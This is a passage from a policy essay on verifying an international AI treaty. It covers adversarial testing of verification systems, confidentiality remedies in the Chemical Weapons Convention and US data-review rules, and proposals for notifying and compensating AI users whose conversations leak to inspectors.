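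Both governments could let outsiders attack any verification system before inspectors install it. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods, which helped both countries ratify an older treaty in 1990. At Lucid Computing's test site for AI verification, the government-funded attackers have technical authority over the test plan, according to Amodo. Such attackers usually try to hide a violation. They should also try to recover a user's conversation from the data the inspectorate receives, and publish the finding if they succeed.

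The weakest safeguard in existing treaties is the remedy for someone whose secrets leak. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit commercial factories, has detailed rules on confidentiality. The organisation that implements it can discipline an inspector who breaks them and waive the inspector's immunity in serious cases, and a special commission handles disputes with states. But under the convention, the organisation is not liable for its staff's breaches. A factory owner can at least ask its government to complain, while an AI user in a third country might not be able to do even that.

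Data protection law offers a partial model. In 2022 the United States created a review court for Europeans who believe that American intelligence agencies mishandled their data. They complain through their own country's regulator and don't have to prove that anyone spied on them. However, the court doesn't tell them whether anyone did, only that either the review found no violation or the court ordered a remedy.

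An AI treaty could be more open with users, because the company knows which conversations the verifier sampled. The company could tell each affected user after a delay, unless an investigation was still under way. If users had asked it to store nothing about them, it would need to notify them without keeping their contact details, such as through a notice in the app. The treaty could also make the company pay for any harm from a leak and let it reclaim the money from the inspectorate. Users could then sue the company in an ordinary court instead of trying to sue an international body with immunity, and the company would have a financial reason to guard conversations as carefully as its model weights.
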